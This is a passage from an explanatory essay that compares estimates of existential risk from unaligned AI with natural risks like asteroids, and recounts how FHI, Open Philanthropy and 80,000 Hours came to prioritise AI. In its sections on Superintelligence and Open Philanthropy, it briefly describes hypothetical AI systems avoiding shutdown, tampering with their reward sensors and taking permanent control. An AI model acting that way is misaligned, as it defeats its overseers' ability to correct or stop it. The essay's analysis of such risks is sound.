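| 1 in 10 | Unaligned AI |
| 1 in 30 | Engineered pandemics; man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen |
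| 1 in 50 | Other anthropogenic risks |
| 1 in 1,000 | Nuclear war; climate change; other damage to the environment |
| 1 in 10,000 | Supervolcanoes; natural pandemics |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Asteroids and comets |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Exploding stars |

Ord put all natural risk together, not counting pandemics, at 1 in 10,000, and all existential risk at 1 in 6.

"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity. Ord explained his estimate of the risk from it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they did, he saw an 80% chance that humanity would survive and remain in charge of its future. The remaining 20% chance, multiplied by the 50%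 chance of creating such an intelligence, gives an overall risk of about 10%.

Ord was thus less confident than the surveyed AI researchers that the technology would arrive, although he was asking about a slightly different technology. His total is higher because he thought its arrival was four times as likely to end in disaster. He argued that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own fate because of their unique cognitive abilities, and that a more intelligent machine would take this advantage away. This is a reason to worry, but it does not explain why the chance of disaster should be 20% rather than 2%.

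His figures also allow for people reacting to the danger. If humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks, he would have put the total at about 1 in 3.

The gap between AI and asteroids grew from 200-fold in the 80,000 Hours article to 100,000-fold in Ord's table, mostly because the asteroid figure fell. Ord's number for AI was 2.5 times the earlier one, while his number for asteroids and comets was 200 times smaller. The two asteroid figures, published three years apart, were estimates of different things. The 1 in 5,000 was the chance of any impact by a body over 1 km, before taking account of what Spaceguard had found, whereas Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe after most of the search was done.

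### How wrong the AI figure would have to be

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI would have to be 100,000 times too high for AI to be only as dangerous as asteroids and comets, and 1,000 times too high for it to be only as dangerous as all natural risks combined. The 1,000 figure excludes natural pandemics, which Ord counts separately because modern life may have changed how dangerous they are. Including them lowers it to 500.

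Ord puts the chance of superhuman AI this century at 50%. If he is right, AI falls below his total for natural risk only if the chance of losing control of it is less than 1 in 5,000. Someone who ranked it there would have to be more than 99.98% confident that humanity would stay in charge. To rank AI below asteroids, the chance of losing control would have to be less than 1 in 500,000.

AI would still rank well above natural risks even if the total risk were much lower. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. If a tenth of that came from AI, the risk from AI would be ten times Ord's figure for natural risk.

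### The forecasting tournament

Ord's estimates were one person's judgement, and the 2008 survey took its participants a few minutes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a more thorough exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. From June to October they made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on the longer-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for how well they predicted one another's answers.

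Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.0043% from non-anthropogenic causes. The median AI expert put extinction from AI at 3%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* points out that the question on non-anthropogenic causes left out natural diseases. In a separate survey afterwards, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural diseases at 0.0018%.

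The superforecasters' figure for AI is less than a twenty-fifth of Ord's, but about 90 times their figure for natural causes, or about 60 times if natural diseases are included. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave AI only 0.088%, which is still 20 times the natural figure. Ord's figure is higher partly because it covers more than extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so if an AI took permanent control and left a billion people alive, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe but the tournament would not count it as extinction.

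The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a lesser disaster, giving them a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 2.13% for AI. The estimates were 0.05% for non-anthropogenic causes and, in the later survey, 1% for natural diseases. As in 2008, AI's rank among man-made dangers depended on the severity of the disaster. AI ranked above natural hazards at both levels of severity in the tournament, whereas the 2008 respondents had thought a natural pandemic more likely than AI to kill a million people and equally likely to kill a billion.

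At least one published estimate puts the risk from AI below Ord's total for natural risks, though still above his figure for asteroids and comets. The lowest of the outside figures that Hadshar lists for extinction from AI is 0.0005% by 2120, or 1 in 200,000. That is a twentieth of Ord's total for natural risks and five times his figure for asteroids and comets.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither camp had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which people can do with less risk of embarrassment when the outcome is far off. Those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. A later exercise brought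 together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%.

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the superforecasters' low estimates rested partly on doubts about how far AI would advance. In a later survey, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Progress since 2022 has made their doubts harder to justify, so the same people might well give higher estimates today.

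### Comparing a measurement with a guess

Critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object that the comparison sets a measured frequency beside a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a theory reliable enough to calculate with. Asteroid forecasters have thousands of observed small impacts and well-understood physics. AI forecasters, they say, must rely on personal judgement, because no past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligence and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. In the tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts and the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least 100.

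A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. Somebody could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while overstating the risk from AI ten-thousandfold, which is more than enough to rank AI above all natural hazards by mistake.

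Freitas-Groff (2023) had already tried to supply some of the missing past cases. In *AI Reference Classes* he used classes of comparable events to collect benchmarks for the likelihood of human extinction, or of AI capturing humanity's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

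*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the objection using Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, a person's new odds on a hypothesis are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Measurements of an asteroid's orbit are far more probable if it will hit Earth than if it will miss, or the reverse, so people who start with different estimates end up with the same one. Another year of AI progress without disaster is about as probable if AI will end badly as if it won't. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and people who began at 10% and 0.1% stay near those estimates.

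A commenter replied that astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact could still work out what a Moon-sized rock would do to it, and that the world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. The essay's author answered that those astronomers would agree on the physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about which mechanisms matter. This answer explains the deadlock in the tournament fairly well, but it goes too far if it means that no evidence could change anyone's mind. The superforecasters raised their own estimate more than fourfold on the single assumption that general AI arrives.

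The contrast with asteroids is also less clear-cut than the critics suggest. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an average century has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km, and that the chance for the coming century is at most a hundredth of that. His table nevertheless gives the risk as 1 in a million. The difference must come from comets, smaller asteroids and his opinion of how well humanity would cope, and only part of that is measured. He described all the numbers in the table as his own subjective estimates, which he had tried to keep separate from the scientific ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude".

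At the 2008 conference, Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand had argued that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the chance of a flaw in the calculation may be far larger than the probability itself. For the biggest asteroids, the effect of such a flaw is limited, because if the catalogue turned out to be worthless, the estimate would return to the long-run average of 1 in 1.5 million. AI has no long-run average, so an error in Ord's reasoning could make his estimate too high or too low by almost any amount.

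Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament, defended the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She concedes that people can agree on a base rate for asteroids but not for AI. However, she argues that governments constantly have to judge dangers without one, such as the escalation of a war, and that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. She also values how forecasts change over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where she worked, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while commentators were still contradicting one another. This is a good example of forecasting, but the question had a clear answer within weeks, unlike questions about extinction.

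The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken, rather than strengthen, the case for reducing it. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the future is worth only five times as much as a single century. Removing all risk for the present century raises this to six, a gain of just one century, because the risk returns in the next. The stakes are astronomical only if the risk later falls and stays low. Ord expects it to, if humanity survives. He told Wiblin and colleagues that such a dangerous period could last a handful of centuries at most, since people will either reduce the risk or fail. Thorstad's argument doesn't change AI's ranking above asteroids, but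 it implies that a high estimate of AI risk is not enough on its own to justify working on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should quote 1 in 10 as though someone had measured it. But the ranking would hold even if the probability were much lower. Anyone who puts AI below all natural hazards must be confident that its risk is under about 1 in 10,000, and that too would be a subjective probability, with no past cases or theory behind it. Critics can fairly answer that nobody has measured the risk of an alien invasion either, and that governments rightly ignore it. AI differs because several large companies are openly trying to build machines more capable than people, while no one has seen aliens preparing to invade.

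## How the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours put AI first

Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than asteroids might still have reason to work on asteroids, because other people may already be working on the danger from AI, or nobody may know how to reduce it. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours chose their priorities with a three-part test, and the Future of Humanity Institute picked its research topics in a similar way.

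### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Importance is how much is at stake in a problem, neglectedness is how little anyone is doing about it, and tractability is how much additional effort would help. 80,000 Hours calls these scale, neglectedness and solvability. In *A framework for comparing global problems*, it adds a fourth factor, personal fit, because its readers are choosing careers.

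80,000 Hours later made the test more mathematical. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it. The three parts can then be multiplied. For a small extra sum of money:

good done ≈ value of solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling the spending × (extra sum ÷ current spending)

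An extra $1 million increases funding by 10% for a problem that gets $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% for one that gets $10 billion. The forum essay *Against neglectedness* objects that some projects do almost no good until they are complete, and that even a brief look at a cause is better evidence than its neglectedness. Controlling a superintelligence may be such a project, since a safety method that works half the time might be worth very little.

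Asteroids score well on tractability, but when Open Philanthropy briefly studied them in March 2013, little of the risk was left and NASA was already working on the rest. A donor could have backed the B612 Foundation, a non-profit trying to raise $450 million for a space telescope that would catalogue 90% of the asteroids over 140 m. Alan Harris had calculated that spending about $1 billion over 16 years would cut expected deaths from 64 a year to 33, which works out at roughly $2 million per death avoided. The cost per death avoided would be lower if the catalogue stayed useful long after the survey ended, but some health charities could save a life for a few thousand dollars.

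### The institute's research

In its first years the Future of Humanity Institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for that work. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its members already worried about AI risk, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on threats including asteroid impacts, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*).

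In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole project. He circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

While the book was under way, Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which based its case on how many people could live in the future. If the Earth can support at least ten million billion more human lives, then lowering the chance of an existential disaster by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average. This argument applies to asteroids as well as AI, so it made the whole field seem more important without changing how the risks ranked.

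*Superintelligence* (2014) made the case about AI in particular, mainly through two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so greater intelligence need not make it kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead machines to the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Together they imply that dangerous behaviour could be common unless designers work to prevent it. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom had described a disaster that began with a particular programming mistake.

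The book became a bestseller, but not everyone accepted its argument. The economist Robin Hanson, an associate of the institute, expected machines to overtake people too gradually, and under too many different owners, for any single machine to take control. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, doubted that anyone could predict so far ahead.

The institute's AI work expanded after the book came out. It opened a strategic AI research centre in 2016 and a programme on AI governance in 2017, which became its largest team. It also had a team working on biological risks. In *Best problems to work on?* Sandberg, who worked at the institute, ranked AI third among existential risks for humanity, behind nuclear war and biotechnology. He thought AI might still come first for groups like his own, which could do something about its neglect.

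### Open Philanthropy from 2014 to 2016

Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. In June 2014, staff member Alexander Berger tentatively concluded in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that natural risks were smaller than man-made ones. He relied partly on humanity's long survival and partly on brief studies of particular hazards. Large volcanic eruptions worried him more than asteroids, but he rated them low on tractability.

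Berger ranked biosecurity first among the causes he would choose, since natural pandemics were already a serious threat and new biotechnology might bring worse ones. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but foundations gave little. He ranked research on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and on rules for its use second. This research received about $10 million a year worldwide.

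AI came third, and Berger was not confident that it belonged there. Most AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous machines, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen a rigorous public defence of their view, and he thought one would be worth funding even if it showed they were right.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the project, added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes justified working on it even with a fairly low chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether experts were inactive because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or because nobody had taken the problem up, and he guessed the latter.

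In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy, which had paused its own investigation when it heard the conference was planned, sent two people and called the result a "major update". An open letter after the conference showed that many people with relevant expertise thought AI carried real risks and that useful research could start at once. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research.

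Musk's funding made AI less neglected, and Open Philanthropy was unsure what would be left for it to fund. It kept biosecurity as its top priority, partly because that large and complicated field suited a full-time specialist. It placed AI in the next group, along with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Asteroids were not among its priorities in 2014 or 2015.

The organisations already working on AI risk were still small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed annual budgets of about $1 million each for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

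Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

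Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident "does not have a high overall likelihood", given that people would take precautions. He also worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technology. His case for prioritizing AI rested on how much was at stake and how few people were working on it. Musk had by then turned his attention to OpenAI, a new AI research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

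Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether AI risk was tractable, because research done at the time might be irrelevant to the machines that eventually mattered. He became more hopeful because transformative AI might arrive soon enough for current methods to be relevant, and because researchers had identified technical problems they could already study. One problem concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A system trained to get a high score in a video game does so by playing well, but a more capable one acting in the real world might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and resist being switched off.

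At first Open Philanthropy committed mainly senior staff time rather than money, because it had few grants ready to make. It then gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The institute did not spend all of this on AI, and much of the second grant went unspent because the university restricted hiring. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile decided against funding asteroid work.

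### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours started with health in poor countries and then considered factory farming and future generations. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd credits the Future of Humanity Institute with introducing the organisation to the radical implications of caring about future generations. The staff had come across the arguments about AI in 2009 and were sceptical.

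In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a full profile of the problem, illustrated with AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players the month before. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first that year and health in developing countries last, rating AI over a thousand times as promising (Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*). A later version of the profile by Robert Wiblin, republished by American Security Today, gives these scores.

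| Part of the test | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1 to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe from AI within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

On these figures, an extra $10 million a year would remove 1% of an AI risk of between 1% and 10%, lowering the chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The whole remaining risk of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact was about 1 in 100,000 over a century, so the spending on AI would reduce the chance of catastrophe at least ten times as much as removing the asteroid risk completely.

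The 1% estimate for solvability is the weak point, because nobody had measured it. If doubling the effort removed only 0.1% of the AI risk, and that risk was at the low end of the range, AI's advantage would disappear. Finishing the asteroid search would still cost more than doubling the effort on AI safety. NASA's existing budget for the search was about $20 million a year, more than twice the $9 million that Wiblin expected the whole world to spend on AI safety in 2017.

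80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for more than a year when it published its 2017 article on existential risk, which gave AI about a 4% chance of causing a major disaster. Yet the article's discussion of the dangers opened with the heading "How likely are you to be killed by an asteroid?" 80,000 Hours was answering readers who thought extinction almost impossible. In one survey, over 30% of respondents put the chance of it within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. 80,000 Hours used astronomers' figures for asteroids as a simple way to show that this was too low, then immediately said that man-made risks were far larger. Beckstead, Singer and Wage had similarly started with asteroids, as a danger people could understand and do something about, before turning to engineered diseases, nuclear war and other threats.

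In January 2022 Todd commented on the forum copy of *The case for reducing existential risk* (Todd 2017) that if he were writing it again, he would probably put less emphasis on asteroids and nuclear war, because he thought those risks were small. The 2017 article used asteroids as an introductory example, so his comment does not show that 80,000 Hours had moved from asteroids to AI.

### Why the priorities changed

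Better arguments explain part of the change. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had set out the basic danger by 2002, but *Superintelligence* gave sceptics a detailed case to examine. Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented. When he came across the idea in 2007, he assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it. One possible reason was that people could build AI as a passive tool instead of an agent with its own goals.

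Karnofsky changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how people received *Superintelligence* and heard reports from the Puerto Rico conference. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' lack of concern was weak evidence that AI was safe. This removed his main objection, but it did not show that a catastrophe was likely, and he did not claim that it did.

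Visible progress in AI best explains why 80,000 Hours put AI first. Todd dates that choice to 2016 and points out that a neural network, AlphaGo, mastered Go that year, much sooner than expected. Progress also mattered to Karnofsky, who wrote that he would not have given AI such a high priority if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible. It explains less about the Future of Humanity Institute, which turned to AI about five years before AlphaGo's victory. Later progress strengthened all three organizations' case for putting AI first. According to Todd, the median forecast on Metaculus for artificial general intelligence fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five.

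The three organisations also shared people and money. Dewey moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy, where he ran the AI programme. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that Open Philanthropy's senior staff were spending a lot of their time on the subject. 80,000 Hours consulted him, Bostrom and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, for its AI profile. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute helped 80,000 Hours design its scoring system, and Toby Ord had a role in both organisations. Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder. It has also funded *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of the institute.

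Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. Berger noted in 2014 that most people who compared global catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He tried to find critics, and by May 2016 he and his team had spoken to 25 AI researchers outside their circle. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

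The network only partly explains why these organisations put AI first. For years Karnofsky gave little weight to the views of many effective altruists, and Open Philanthropy put two other causes ahead of AI in 2014 despite its close ties to the movement. The Future of Humanity Institute took up AI without a push from a big donor. About 60% of its money up to 2016 came from Oxford's Martin School, which supported research on many kinds of future problem, and Open Philanthropy's large grants came after *Superintelligence*. The network probably did more to spread the conclusion that AI should come first, and to fund work on AI, than to produce that conclusion.

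In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued more broadly that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on a techno-utopian view of the future that most people do not share, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks matter for everyone. This is a strong objection to measuring disaster by the loss of a posthuman future, but a weaker one to ranking AI above asteroids, which doesn't depend on that view. A 4% chance that AI kills 10 billion people this century amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people alive at the time. Asteroids, at under 100 expected deaths a year, account for fewer than 10,000 over the century. Critics can still reject the 4% and fairly complain that the people who supplied such figures often worked for, advised or funded one another.

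### The three organisations by 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020, after years of friction over administration, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and many researchers left. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. By then, according to its closing statement, AI companies and government agencies had taken up topics that the institute had once struggled to establish in a single department.

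Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours has focused further on AI. In June 2025 it put a profile of AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of problems and began adding other problems that advanced AI might create or worsen (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). In February 2026 it published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which compares the coming of AI to the invention of the plough and the steam engine.
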